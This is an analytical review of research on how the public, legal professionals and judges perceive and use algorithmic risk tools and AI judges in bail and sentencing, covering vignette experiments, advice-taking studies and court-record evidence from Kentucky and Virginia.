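Researchers can isolate the effect of the algorithm with a vignette experiment, in which they give randomly chosen groups different versions of a short story, such as one with a human judge and one with a machine, and compare the groups' ratings. Polls can't do this because everyone answers the same question. Much of this research concerns fully automated judges, which differ greatly from tools that give a human judge a risk estimate.

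Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, ran two experiments on human and robot judges to test whether a "day in court" requires a human to hear the case. The National Center for State Courts (2023) lists three of the scenarios: a refund claim for a damaged camera, bail before trial, and a sentence for manslaughter. The party or defendant lost in each, which makes for a demanding test because winners have little reason to complain about the procedure.

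People rated the human judge as fairer than the robot judge, a difference Chen and colleagues call the human–AI fairness gap. The gap narrowed when the robot judge gave the losing side a hearing, and also when people could interpret its decision. In some circumstances, people rated robot court as no less fair than human court, so the researchers conclude that the public may not see human judges as having a permanent advantage in fairness.

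Part of the objection to a robot judge seems to be an objection to any judge who doesn't listen or explain. But a court that can offer a hearing before a machine can usually offer one before a human too, so the relevant comparison for that court is between the two judges under equally good procedures.

A defendant assessed with the PSA already has a human judge, and the tool's score is easy to interpret because it is a sum of nine entries. However, the hearing is less reassuring than it sounds, because what the defendant says about a new job or a sick parent can change how the judge uses the score but not the score itself.

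The best-documented effect of replacing a judge comes from a civil case. Yalcin, Themeli and colleagues (2022), in *Perceptions of Justice By Algorithms*, asked Americans recruited online to imagine that they and their spouse had agreed to divorce. Half read that an experienced local judge would handle the case, and the rest read that fully automated artificial intelligence would resolve it by applying legislation and case law. The first experiment had 608 participants and the second had 1,214.

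People trusted the human judge more than the AI judge. The average ratings on a nine-point scale were 6.64 and 5.71 in the first experiment, and 6.58 and 5.65 in the second. The second gap is 0.53 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random person from the human-judge group would report more trust than a random person from the AI group about 65% of the time. The AI judge's average rating was still above the midpoint of the scale, so on average people did not distrust it.

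The gap was about twice as large when the researchers asked people how likely they were to submit their case to the court. On an eleven-point scale, the human judge scored 8.39 and the AI judge 5.61, and the repeat experiment found a similar gap of 1.04 standard deviations. People were less willing to submit their case to the AI judge even though they expected it to be faster and cheaper.

Yalcin and colleagues also varied the complexity of the case. Some participants read about a simple divorce, some about one with technical complications such as a mortgage and an inheritance, and some about one with emotional complications such as the partner's mental health problems. Technical complications barely affected trust in the AI judge, while emotional ones lowered it. In the second experiment, both kinds of complication lowered trust in the human judge. The effect of complexity on the gap between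 the two judges was small, explaining at most 1% of the variation in trust.

Sentencing hearings are emotionally complicated, so the public may be especially wary of algorithms there. This extrapolates from evidence about a divorce, but the intuition is reasonable, since the bail judges who outperformed the risk tool in Angelova and colleagues' study gave more weight to factors like mental health.

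### When a machine advises the judge

People object much less when the judge keeps control. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes and found that people tend to support AI that adds to human ability and are more sceptical of AI that replaces human judgment. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, in *Fair governance with humans and machines*, tested procedures ranging from fully human to fully automated, using descriptions of public decisions about predictive policing, school admissions and refugees.

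*Algorithms in the court* (Barysė and Sarel, 2023) reports an experiment in which participants thought the fully automated procedure was the least fair, but also had reservations about the fully human one. They gave the best ratings to procedures that combined automation with a lot of human involvement. None of the experiment's three settings was a criminal court, but the result contradicts the idea that any use of an algorithm makes a procedure look less fair.

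Barysė and Sarel asked at which stage of a case automation is acceptable. They divided a judge's work into gathering information, analysing it, choosing a decision and carrying it out. For each stage, 269 Lithuanians chose which of five levels of automation, from none to full, would best ensure a fair verdict. The respondents were volunteers recruited through legal news sites, Facebook groups and personal contacts, and about a fifth were lawyers.

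For gathering information, 40% chose the middle level of automation, at which a computer collects and filters material and highlights what is relevant. At each of the other three stages, 17% to 21% chose the middle level, and the most popular choice was the low level. On average, people wanted about half a level less automation at these stages than in gathering information. Lawyers wanted less automation than others did in carrying out the decision.

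Risk tools belong to the analysis stage, where the most popular answer was "low" automation, meaning that the computer analyses the data and makes predictions while the human is responsible for interpreting them. Courts where judges read PSA scores already have much the same arrangement. Barysė and Sarel see their results as a reason for judges to avoid technology after the information-gathering stage, but the results support advisory tools more than that conclusion suggests. However, the survey questions were about verdicts in general, with no mention of crime.

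Fine and colleagues provide the most direct comparison. They recruited 1,800 US adults through the online platform Prolific, balancing the sample by gender and including about 600 Black, 600 Hispanic and 600 white participants. Half read about a bail decision and half about a sentence. Each participant read one of three versions:

- the judge relied entirely on their own expertise;
- the judge consulted an AI tool but also used their expertise;
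- the judge relied entirely on the AI tool.

The third version still has a human judge, so participants who disliked it may have been objecting to a judge who no longer decided independently as much as to the algorithm.

Participants chose words to describe the decision, such as "honesty" or "biased", and the researchers scored each positive word +1 and each negative word −1. Participants also answered questions about procedural justice and legitimacy on five-point scales. The table below gives the averages. The last two columns show how far the average for each judge who used AI fell below that for the judge who used expertise alone, in standard deviations calculated from the published figures.

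| Measure | Expertise alone | Expertise with AI | AI alone | Gap, expertise with AI | Gap, AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word score | 7.20 | 5.59 | 1.41 | 0.40 | 1.24 |
| Procedural justice (1–5) | 3.44 | 3.35 | 3.21 | 0.19 | 0.43 |
| Legitimacy (1–5) | 3.32 | 3.24 | 3.14 | 0.20 | 0.41 |

Consulting AI lowered the judge's score on every measure, but by less than half as much as relying on it entirely. The word scores also differed between bail and sentencing, with the judge who relied entirely on AI scoring 2.08 for a bail decision and 0.81 for a sentence. This fits the idea that people mind automation more where they expect moral judgment, though the two scales showed no such pattern.

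The scales show much smaller effects than the words, probably because most of their items were not about the judge in the story. On the procedural justice scale, only one of the four items was about that judge. The other three were about judges in general, for instance whether they consider all sides of an issue, and one story is unlikely to change such opinions much. If the story affected only the item about that judge, the gap of 0.23 points between expertise alone and AI alone would correspond to a gap of 0.92 on that item. The legitimacy scale has the same weakness, with six general items out of seven. Its results are good evidence that one judge's use of AI hardly affects people's view of judges in general, but they don't reliably show how it affects people's view of that judge.

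No participants in these experiments learned that the algorithm forecasts better than a judge, so the results show a preference for human judges but not algorithm aversion in the strict sense.

### Black, Hispanic and white respondents

Polls give a mixed picture of whether Black and Hispanic Americans accept algorithms in criminal justice. In the Pew poll, 61% of Black respondents thought the parole score was unfair to prisoners, compared with 49% of white and 38% of Hispanic respondents. In the Harris Poll, most people who had been mistreated by the justice system, particularly Black and Hispanic people, would take their chances with an AI judge.

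Both results can be true because Pew asked whether a score is fair, while Harris asked whether a machine is preferable to a human judge. Black respondents who expect a score to be biased may expect a judge to be more biased. Fine and colleagues cite a survey in which 84% of Black adults thought that courts and law enforcement treat Black people less fairly than white people. But different people answered the Pew and Harris questions, so this explanation is only a guess.

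The Californian survey can't settle the matter. Only 6.4% of its respondents were Black, which is about 27 people.

Fine and colleagues designed their sample to compare Black, white and Hispanic participants, and found that the effect of AI on judges' perceived legitimacy did not differ significantly by race. Black participants gave judges higher legitimacy ratings overall (3.30, against 3.21 from white and 3.19 from Hispanic participants), whether or not the judge used AI. These results do not support the claim in the study's abstract that Black participants trusted AI-augmented decisions more than the other groups did and saw them as fairer.

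For procedural justice the groups did differ, in a way that depended on the type of decision.

| Decision and judge | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bail, expertise alone | 3.48 | 3.36 | 3.38 |
| Bail, expertise with AI | 3.36 | 3.33 | 3.38 |
| Bail, AI alone | 3.09 | 3.21 | 3.15 |
| Sentencing, expertise alone | 3.59 | 3.44 | 3.41 |
| Sentencing, expertise with AI | 3.32 | 3.37 | 3.37 |
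| Sentencing, AI alone | 3.49 | 3.09 | 3.21 |

Black participants rated the judge who relied entirely on AI lower than White or Hispanic participants did in the bail story, but higher in the sentencing story. When the judge only consulted AI, which is how courts use risk tools, Black participants' ratings fell by 0.12 points for bail and 0.27 for sentencing. White participants' ratings fell by 0.00 and 0.04, and Hispanic participants' by 0.03 and 0.07. If anything, consulting AI lowered the judge's ratings more among Black participants than among the other two groups.

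Each figure in the table is based on only about 100 people. The jump from 3.09 to 3.49 is unlikely to be sampling error, but no theory predicted that Black participants would accept a judge's total reliance on AI in sentencing and reject it in bail. Fine and colleagues suggest that Black participants may see AI as a check on judges' discretion. But these participants gave their highest ratings in both stories to the judge who used no AI, which would be odd if that explanation were right. Researchers would need to repeat the experiment before a court could rely on the pattern.

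The same participants rated how much they trusted AI tools in the justice system and how much they thought judges trusted those tools. People who thought judges trusted AI more also trusted it more themselves. The link was stronger among Black participants, whose own trust was 0.65 points higher for each additional point of trust they attributed to judges, compared with 0.38 among white participants. Fine and colleagues conclude that endorsement by judges is critical to public trust. But they did not vary judges' attitudes experimentally, and people who trust AI may assume that judges do too.

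Treating "minority respondents" as one group also makes little sense. Hispanic respondents were the least worried about the parole score in the Pew poll, yet in the sentencing story Hispanic participants penalised total reliance on AI the most.

### What a vignette cannot show about defendants

Very few of the people in this research had ever been defendants. In the Californian survey, 79% had never been arrested. Barysė and Sarel deliberately recruited 143 people with court experience, but these were mostly witnesses, litigants and lawyers. Only four had been defendants in a criminal case.

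Some of the questions in the divorce experiments would make no sense to a defendant. The largest effect was on people's willingness to submit their case to the court. A couple can postpone a divorce or settle their affairs elsewhere, but someone arrested for shoplifting can't decline a bail hearing.

A vignette also makes the algorithm unnaturally prominent. Participants in Fine and colleagues' experiment read a short description in which the use of AI was varied, and then rated the judge. A real defendant has many other things to react to, such as the judge's manner, the quality of the defence lawyer and above all the decision. A defendant might leave a bail hearing as short as those in the mid-Atlantic city without knowing that a score existed.

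Public acceptance may depend more on the outcome than on the tool. Fine and colleagues cite research suggesting that people consider algorithmic decisions more legitimate when the results are favourable. A shoplifter may be content with the tool if his score sends him home with a court reminder, but resent it if the same score puts him under intensive supervision. The party or defendant lost in Chen and colleagues' scenarios, so they cover only reactions to unfavourable results.

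The experiments also measure only first impressions, whereas a defendant with several arrests may have seen many judges and perhaps several risk scores. Yalcin and colleagues note that attitudes may change with repeated exposure to an algorithmic judge, and that people in countries with little confidence in their courts may trust such a judge more than Americans do.

Researchers and courts care about legitimacy largely because it is supposed to make people obey. None of these studies tracked whether people obeyed. To test whether a risk tool weakens obedience, researchers could give judges risk scores in a randomly chosen set of cases, ask defendants afterwards how fair the process was, and check who came back to court.

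## Do people follow the algorithm's advice when they judge a defendant?

Many people who object to algorithms in court use their advice when asked to judge a defendant themselves. Polls and vignettes measure what people think of a court that uses an algorithm. In other experiments, participants take the judge's place. They read about a defendant, estimate the risk or choose a decision, and see advice they are free to ignore.

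### The same advice from a crowd, a judge or an algorithm

Kennedy, Waggoner and Ward, in *Trust in Public Policy Algorithms* (2019; final version 2022), tested how people respond to advice about political events and reoffending, including in an experiment on a national sample of Americans. Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues, in *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals’ Trust in Algorithms* (2025), ran a similar experiment with 1,019 people who had worked in law enforcement or the law.

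The professionals read eight short profiles of real defendants from Broward County, each with the defendant's sex, age, charge and criminal record. The researchers had left out defendants with very high or very low COMPAS scores, because those cases would have been too obvious. Participants estimated the chance that the defendant would commit another felony within two years. They then saw another estimate and could revise their own. The researchers chose at random whether to attribute the advice to:

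- a survey of 286 people like the participant;
- a judge with more than ten years' experience of criminal cases;
- an algorithm that computer scientists and criminal justice researchers had developed from thousands of past defendants' records.

The advice itself was the same under all three labels. The table compares the results with those from the national sample.

| Result | National sample | Professionals |
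|---|---|---|
| Share giving the advice less than half weight | 72% | 79% |
| Extra weight for the judge over the crowd | 7% | 12% |
| Extra weight for the algorithm over the judge | 6% | 6% |
| Final estimate with the crowd's advice, compared with the judge's | 3.5 points further from the advice | 6 points further from the advice |
| Final estimate with the algorithm's advice, compared with the judge's | 2 points closer to the advice | 1 point closer (not significant) |

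Both groups gave an algorithm's advice more weight than an experienced judge's, a pattern called algorithm appreciation, but the effect was only 6%. If that means an extra 0.06 in weight of advice, a participant who put a defendant's risk at 60% and then heard an estimate of 30% would move less than 2 points further toward that estimate when it came from an algorithm.

The professionals gave significantly more weight to the algorithm's advice than to the judge's, but their final estimates were not significantly closer to the algorithm's advice than to the judge's. The distance measure doesn't adjust for where people started, so a participant who starts 5 points from the advice and doesn't move ends up closer to it than one who starts 40 points away and moves halfway. Weight does adjust for the starting point, though tiny movements can inflate it. Together, the two measures show that the professionals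 trusted the algorithm at least as much as they trusted the judge, and trusted both clearly more than the crowd.

The labels also differed in how much evidence lay behind the advice. The judge was one person, whereas the algorithm drew on thousands of cases, so a sensible participant might give the algorithm more weight. That can't be the whole explanation, since Kennedy, Waggoner and Ward found that people trusted algorithms more than other advisers even after reading that humans were just as good at the task.

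The results for professionals are of little use for understanding judges, because only 2.8% of the sample, about 29 people, had been judges. Kennedy and colleagues considered this too few to include in their comparison of professions, which found no significant differences between police, paralegals and lawyers. Many of the lawyers may never have handled a criminal case, because the researchers could not afford to recruit only criminal justice specialists. They also did not select people with experience of algorithms, because earlier interviews had suggested that most legal professionals do not recognise the tools they use as algorithms.

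### Which features of a tool do people care about?

In a conjoint experiment, people choose between pairs of products whose features vary at random, and researchers infer from those choices how much each feature matters. Kennedy, Waggoner and Ward used this method to study algorithms and concluded that several features scholars often worry about matter little to the public.

Some of the concerns scholars raise do matter to people, however. Waggoner, Kennedy and colleagues (2019), in *Big Data and Trust in Public Policy Automation*, asked 661 online workers to choose between algorithms that a judge might use in sentencing. The descriptions varied in what role humans played, where the data came from, how many defendants it covered, how many facts were used about each defendant, who designed the algorithm, and how open its code was. Participants strongly favoured open code and human involvement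 at the point of decision.

They also preferred algorithms built on more data, although the descriptions included no information about accuracy. When they ranked the features directly, more than 200 of them put dataset size first, making it the most common first choice. The number of facts about each defendant came second. That number is a poor sign of quality in this field, since the two-fact formula matched COMPAS. People who rely on it would probably choose COMPAS over the nine-factor PSA, even though its extra facts don't show that it is better.

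The 661 workers in the conjoint experiment chose between two descriptions of algorithms, which is still a form of stated trust. None of them had to decide how far to move an estimate because of the algorithm they had chosen.

### Distrust in words, reliance in practice

After the eight profiles, Kennedy and colleagues asked the professionals why they had or had not trusted the advice. One did not trust the algorithm because "I have no idea what it's calculating", yet gave its advice 4.5% more weight than other advice. Another wrote that "Algorithms aren't super reliable for human behaviors", but had changed their estimates completely to match the algorithm's.

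Some participants also relied on the algorithm less than their comments suggested. One who wrote "I trusted all of it" gave the algorithm 10% less weight than the average participant did, and one who wrote "Algorithms are good" gave it no weight.

These examples are hand-picked, so they do not show how common such contradictions were. Some may not be contradictions, since a person can distrust an adviser a good deal and still think the advice justifies a small change in their judgment, even when that means giving it a weight of 0.3.

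On average, the professionals' comments on the advice they had just received were slightly more positive about the algorithm than about the judge or the crowd, although the algorithm attracted both the warmest and the harshest remarks. At the end of the survey, the researchers asked everyone about the growing use of algorithms in bail and sentencing decisions, and the comments were more negative than positive. The professionals' behaviour therefore roughly matched what they said about the advice, but not what they said about algorithms in court. Much of the gap between how far people say they trust algorithms and how far they follow them may come from asking about algorithms in general, as opinion polls nearly always do, and then observing what people do with one particular estimate.

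Waggoner and Kennedy (2022), in *The Role of Personality in Trust in Public Policy Automation*, measured both the trust that 395 online workers expressed in algorithms and the weight they gave to an algorithm's advice. Participants rated statements such as "Using algorithms improves the output quality for organizations", then estimated reoffending much as the professionals had. Those with a strong desire to learn and think things through expressed more trust in algorithms and also gave an algorithm's advice more weight relative to a crowd's. Agreeable people also expressed more trust, but gave the algorithm's advice no extra weight. A court that surveyed its staff about their trust in algorithms before introducing a tool could therefore easily misjudge who would use it.

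The professionals mostly relied on their own judgment, whoever the adviser was. One participant, who had practiced law for almost 40 years and received advice from a judge, mentioned a local judge who had been "in diapers when I passed the bar". The national security professionals whom Logg and colleagues tested also resisted advice from any source.

### When the advice is a sentence

Kennedy and colleagues also gave the professionals a sentencing case. A defendant with no criminal record had pleaded guilty to conspiring to transport cocaine. The state's guidelines suggested 5 to 15 years in prison, but the professionals also received advice that the defendant was a low risk and should serve 2 years. This advice came from a probation officer, the prosecutors, an experienced judge, or an algorithm developed by judges and computer scientists. The professionals then chose a sentence between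 1 and 20 years.

Participants stayed closest to the recommended 2 years when the advice came from the probation officer or the prosecutors. They chose sentences further from it when the advice came from the judge or the algorithm, by about the same amount for each, so the algorithm's earlier small advantage over the judge had disappeared.

One possible reason is that people accept a machine's forecast more readily than its recommendation about punishment. But the sentencing task differed from the risk task in other ways too. It had only one case, participants made no first estimate, and the recommended sentence was three years below the guideline minimum. The prosecutors may have succeeded because a plea for leniency is more convincing from someone whose job is to argue for punishment. Still, the experiment shows that a result about risk estimates may not carry over to sentences.

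In Japanese criminal trials, citizens called lay judges decide the verdict and the sentence together with professional judges. Watamura, Liu and Ioku (2025), in *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials*, asked members of the public in Japan to imagine they were lay judges and choose between prison and a suspended sentence for a killer. Participants received advice from a judge and an AI, one recommending prison and the other a suspended sentence. They read that the judge was very experienced and that the AI had been trained on a great deal of case law.

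Half of the stories included mitigating circumstances, such as domestic violence by the husband the defendant had killed. The researchers expected people to side with the human judge in these cases, which would have made the average answer harsher when the judge recommended prison than when the AI did. But whether the judge or the AI recommended prison made no significant difference in either experiment, with or without mitigating circumstances. On a scale from 1 (suspended sentence) to 8 (prison), the mitigating circumstances themselves lowered the average answer from 5.20 to 3.43 in the first experiment and from 5.98 to 3.64 in the second.

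Watamura and colleagues conclude that people deferred equally to the judge and the AI, but their design can't distinguish this from people ignoring both. If the two gave opposite advice and had equal influence, the average answer would stay the same, just as it would if neither had any influence. The study needed a group that received no advice to tell these explanations apart.

The researchers also excluded participants who answered at least one of three questions about the story wrongly, which removed 948 of 1,735 from the first experiment and 871 of 1,731 from the second. Those who remained were unusually attentive and may have relied on the facts of the case more than most people would. The experiments are indirect evidence about risk tools, since the AI recommended a sentence and did not estimate risk.

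### How often does advice change a forecast?

A bail decision is closer to a yes-or-no answer than to a percentage. In *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019) asked 103 Americans, most of whom had served on a jury, to forecast whether the defendant in each of 50 Broward County cases would commit a crime within two years. Participants then saw the forecast of a "computer program" and could change their answer. The researchers told them that the program resembled one used by judges in the county and was right for 68% of defendants. The program they saw was a logistic regression that the researchers had fitted themselves.

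Participants changed 390 of their 5,150 forecasts (7.6%) after seeing the program's advice. This percentage understates the advice's influence, because 72% of the forecasts already agreed with the program. Of the 1,458 that disagreed, participants changed 340 (23%) to match the program. The other 50 changes were to forecasts that had agreed with it.

In a study by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, harsh advice was more persuasive than lenient advice, measured by the percentage fall in disagreements with the program. Participants' own forecasts were harsher than the program's in 1,149 cases and more lenient in 309. After the advice, the number of harsher forecasts fell by 18% and the number of more lenient ones by 26%. The study reports that lenient advice had more effect, since twice as many changes went towards "no crime" as towards "crime", but participants had many more opportunities to change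 towards "no crime".

*The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (2021), by Riccardo Fogliato, Alexandra Chouldechova and Zachary Lipton, may help explain why the participants were so much harsher than the program. In the paper's experiment, lay people often predicted that someone would be rearrested even when they put the chance well below 50%. They seem to have been answering a different question, perhaps whether the defendant was too risky to release. Someone who thinks this way can fully accept a tool's probability estimate and still reject its yes-or-no forecast.

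In further experiments, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues tried to get people to use the program more. Telling participants after each case what the defendant had really done made no noticeable difference, even when the program got most of the early cases wrong. This fits poorly with Dietvorst and colleagues' finding that people lose confidence in a model after seeing it err. However, each version of the experiment had only 20 participants, too few to detect a modest effect. Participants had also read at the start that the program was wrong about a third of the time, so its mistakes should not have surprised them.

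Paying people for correct forecasts did not make them change their minds more often either. Paying them to agree with the program roughly doubled how often they did. In the stricter version, a participant earned 10p for agreeing, whether or not the forecast was right. Disagreeing earned 20p if the participant was right and cost 50p otherwise, so it made financial sense only for someone at least 86% sure of being right. This group was 64.5% accurate, compared with 61.6% for people with no incentive. Courts cannot properly pay judges to agree, but they could create similar pressure by making judges justify each override.

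### When people see the score first

Judges often see a risk score before forming their own view. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, created a similar situation with 554 online workers in the US. Each participant read descriptions of 25 real felony defendants and estimated, in steps of 10 percentage points, the chance that the defendant would miss court or be arrested before trial. Participants earned more for better estimates. A randomly chosen group also saw an estimate from a "risk score algorithm" next to each description. The algorithm, a machine learning model, used only five facts about each defendant but ranked people about as accurately as the tools courts use.

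Green and Chen compared the average estimates for each defendant from participants who saw the algorithm's score and those who didn't. On average, seeing the score moved the estimate 61% of the way toward it. Participants copied the score exactly in 41% of their estimates.

This is about twice the weight people usually give to advice. People may rely on a score more when they see it before forming their own judgment, an effect psychologists call anchoring. If so, writing down an estimate before looking at the score could help a judge stay independent.

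Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton showed some participants the tool's forecast at once and others only after they had made their own, and found no anchoring. The strong influence that Green and Chen measured may therefore have other causes, such as payment for accuracy or a coarse scale that made copying easy. Fogliato's participants also spent less than ten seconds on most cases, so the result is weak evidence about how a judge who studies the file would behave. It would still be useful for judges to write down a first estimate, because the court could then measure how much the score changes their decisions.

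### Does the defendant's race change how people use the score?

Green and Chen found that people used the same score differently for black and white defendants, but only when the score was higher than what people estimated without it. In those cases, estimates moved 68% of the way to the score for black defendants and 54% for white defendants. When the score was lower, it reduced estimates equally for both groups.

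A higher score raised the average estimate by 7.5 percentage points for black defendants and 6.3 for white defendants, a small difference that could be due to chance.

Participants also went above the score more often for black defendants than for white defendants (30% of estimates versus 22%), and below it less often (29% versus 37%). Race itself did not explain these departures once the researchers took other facts into account. Participants went above the score for defendants with more arrests and convictions, and the black defendants had more of both on average. Participants counted these facts twice, because the score already included them.

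A judge could easily make the same mistake. The young shoplifter's PSA score already includes his pending charge and his missed court date. If the judge reads the score and then raises the estimate because of the missed date, that date is counted twice. The judge could raise the estimate because the defendant has just lost his home without counting anything twice, since the score doesn't include that information.

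### Why following the advice more is not judging better

People can also give weight to bad advice. In their experiment on personality, Waggoner and Kennedy based some of the advice on COMPAS scores and picked the rest at random, and found no difference in the results.

How much weight a person should give the advice depends on how accurate both of them are. Suppose the person's errors and the tool's are unrelated and neither tends to be too high or too low. If h is the person's average squared error and t is the tool's, the weight that gives the most accurate final estimate is:

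best weight = h ÷ (h + t)

If the person and the tool are equally accurate, the best weight for the tool's advice is 0.5. If the person's squared error is twice the tool's, the best weight is about 0.67. A weight of 0.3, typical of advice in general, is best only if the tool's squared error is about 2.3 times the person's. Most participants in these experiments were probably no more accurate than the tool, so they gave its advice too little weight. These figures assume that the person's errors are unrelated to the tool's. In practice they are related, since the person and the tool both rely on the criminal record, and combining their judgments helps less when both make the same mistakes.

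The formula gives one weight for all cases, whereas calibrated reliance means following the tool in the right ones. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues published counts that allow a rough check of whether people did this. Advice raised the participants' accuracy from 60.2% to 61.6%, a net gain of about 72 correct forecasts. They made 390 changes, so about 231 must have corrected a mistake and about 159 must have introduced one.

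This is almost exactly what chance would produce. Adopting the program's forecast every time would have raised accuracy to 68%, which implies that the program was right in about 64% of the disagreements. If participants had picked at random which 340 disagreements to switch to the program's forecast and which 50 agreements to switch away from it, they would have corrected about 232 mistakes. They benefited from the advice only because the program was more accurate than they were. They showed no sign of knowing when it was right, much like most of the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city, whose overrides were no better than random.

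Participants in Green and Chen's experiment also made better estimates with a score than without one, but were less accurate than the score itself. The researchers marked each estimate from 0 to 1, using 1 minus the squared error. They also counted how often participants gave a risk of at least 50% to someone who then behaved well.

| | Average mark | Well-behaved defendants rated 50% or higher |
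|---|---|---|
| People without the score | 0.756 | 17.7% |
| People with the score | 0.786 | 14.8% |
| The score alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

Only 24% of the people who saw the algorithm's score earned a higher average mark than the algorithm did. The more confident participants were less accurate. Participants' opinions of the algorithm's accuracy had no clear relation to how well it had done on their 25 cases, but they had a fair idea of how much the score had influenced them. So people may be able to report their reliance on a tool reasonably well without knowing whether that reliance is justified.

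A more accurate forecast doesn't guarantee a better decision either. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2021), the same two researchers had 2,140 lay people make decisions about either bail or government loans. Seeing a risk assessment improved their forecasts, but in the bail cases it also made their decisions more sensitive to differences in risk, which increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. The score estimates only the chance of a new offence, while a judge also has to consider what jail would do to the defendant's job and family.

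## What do judges and lawyers do with the tools in practice?

In a one-question survey in January 2020, the National Judicial College, which runs courses for judges, asked its former students whether they felt that artificial intelligence ("using computer programs and algorithms") held promise to remove bias from bail and sentencing decisions. Of the 381 judges who replied, 243 (64%) answered no.

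Of the judges, 168 added comments. *Content Analysis of Judges' Sentiments Toward Artificial Intelligence Risk Assessment Tools* (Fine, Le and Miller, 2023) split these into 325 single-idea statements and rated 229 as negative, 63 as positive and 33 as neutral. The most common theme, in 84 statements, was that these decisions involve things only a human can understand. Judges questioned the data or the programming in another 73 statements, defended judicial discretion in 61, and expressed a fear of being replaced in 30.

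Fine, Le and Miller conclude that judges experience algorithm aversion. The comments support this under the loose definition, which covers any dislike of algorithms. But removing bias is a demanding standard, and a judge who regularly uses PSA scores and finds them helpful could still say they don't remove bias. The college also didn't describe a tool, so the judges may have had very different tools in mind. The comments about usefulness were mostly favourable, since 48 statements mentioned a benefit and only 10 said the tools would not be useful.

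The judges also chose whether to reply, and nobody asked them whether they had ever used a risk tool. *Judging Risk*, which combines a survey of judges with a study of how they use risk assessment in sentencing, found that attitudes were divided and use varied greatly. Researchers have mostly used court records to learn what judges do with a risk score.

### Kentucky: an old forecast with a new recommendation

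Kentucky made risk assessment mandatory in bail decisions in 2011, and the legal scholar Megan Stevenson compared decisions before and after the change. According to The Intercept (2020), the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the following months, and rose more among people the tool rated low or moderate risk. By the start of 2016, more than half of the increase was gone. Stevenson told the outlet that judges "were going back to their prior ways".

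The economist Alex Albright found in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2024) that Kentucky's judges had been receiving the tool's forecasts before June 2011. The forecasts stayed the same that month, but judges also began to receive a recommendation, set by the legislature, not to require money bail from defendants with low or moderate scores. Defendants with high scores got no recommendation. This complicates the impression that the judges tried an algorithm and lost faith in it.

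Albright used this in two ways to separate the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the forecast. The first was to compare how bail decisions changed for low and moderate scores with how they changed for high scores over the same period. Anything else that made judges more lenient in general would have affected both groups, so the difference between the two changes estimates the recommendation's effect.

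The second method looked only at defendants close to the line between moderate and high. These people are much alike, but judges might treat them differently anyway because of the word "high". Suppose that before the reform, judges had been lenient 4 percentage points more often just below the line than just above it, and that afterwards the gap was 14 points. The label explains the first 4 points, and the recommendation the other 10. (These numbers are invented.)

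Both methods showed that lenient decisions increased by 10 to 15 percentage points, or about 50%. The relative increase was about the same for marginal cases.

A judge who required money bail from a moderate-risk defendant in May 2011 and waived it for an identical defendant in July had no new information about the risk, so the increase in agreement is hard to interpret as trust in an algorithm. The judge may have been deferring to the legislature or, as Albright proposes, may have felt less exposed to blame if the defendant was rearrested. The later decline in agreement is just as ambiguous. Judges may have lost confidence after seeing released defendants fail, as people did in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, or they may have returned to old habits as the novelty of the policy wore off.

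Black defendants gained less from a lenient recommendation than white defendants with identical scores, mainly because judges in places with more Black defendants responded less to such recommendations. The tool widened a racial gap even though its formula and recommendations were the same across the state.

### Virginia: a ticked box on the sentencing form

Virginia introduced a risk tool statewide in July 2002 for people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud felonies. It applied only to those who had no violent convictions and for whom the state's sentencing guidelines recommended jail or prison. A probation officer or prosecutor fills in a worksheet that gives points for factors such as age, gender, employment, marital status and criminal record. The legislature wanted to divert a quarter of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison, so the state's sentencing commission set a cut-off score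 that about a quarter of defendants fell below.

The judge sees little of the risk assessment. If the defendant scores below the cut-off, the form shows a ticked box labelled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" under the guideline sentence. A judge who wants the score has to look through the worksheets, and the score ranks the defendant without giving a probability of reoffending.

Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, tested whether the box affects sentences by comparing defendants who scored just below the cut-off with those who scored just above it. The two groups are nearly alike except that only one has a ticked box, so a jump in sentences at the cut-off must come from the box. Defendants just below the cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

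Judges therefore did pay attention, but fewer than half of the people with a ticked box received an alternative punishment. By comparison, about 80% of all sentences in Virginia comply with the guidelines. One reason for the difference may be that judges don't have to explain why they ignored the box. They must justify departures from the guidelines in writing, but the box only adds a more lenient option to those that already comply, so a judge who overrides the risk tool by passing the ordinary guideline sentence hasn't departed from the guidelines.

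Some of the overrides must have been bargains between a prosecutor and a defence lawyer that a judge approved, rather than the judge's own decisions. Close to nine in ten felony convictions in the state come from guilty pleas, many with an agreed sentence, and the worksheet is available during the negotiations.

The clearest pattern in the overrides is leniency toward young defendants. Young people reoffend more, so youth adds points in almost every risk tool. Courts, however, have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider the young less blameworthy. Virginia's tool raised the chance of incarceration for defendants under 23 by 4 percentage points compared with older defendants, and their sentences by 12%. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that the increases would have been 15 percentage points and 53% if judges had followed every recommendation.

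A judge who spares a 20-year-old from prison despite a high risk score may believe the forecast but think that a 20-year-old deserves another chance, so "algorithm aversion" is the wrong name for this behaviour. Researchers who assume that judges care only about risk would see the same decision as a forecasting error, so Stevenson and Doleac suspect that earlier research overstated how badly judges predict.

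Other departures are harder to excuse, because judges were more likely to be lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores. Across the state, the researchers found no evidence that the tool increased racial disparities in sentencing, although they couldn't rule out a moderate increase in sentence length. Disparities did grow in the courts where the tool had the most influence.

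The tool didn't change total incarceration of nonviolent offenders, because longer sentences for some offset shorter sentences for others, and there was no robust evidence that it reduced reoffending. The published version of the study (2024) adds that strict adherence to the recommendations would have reduced incarceration but lengthened sentences for young offenders.

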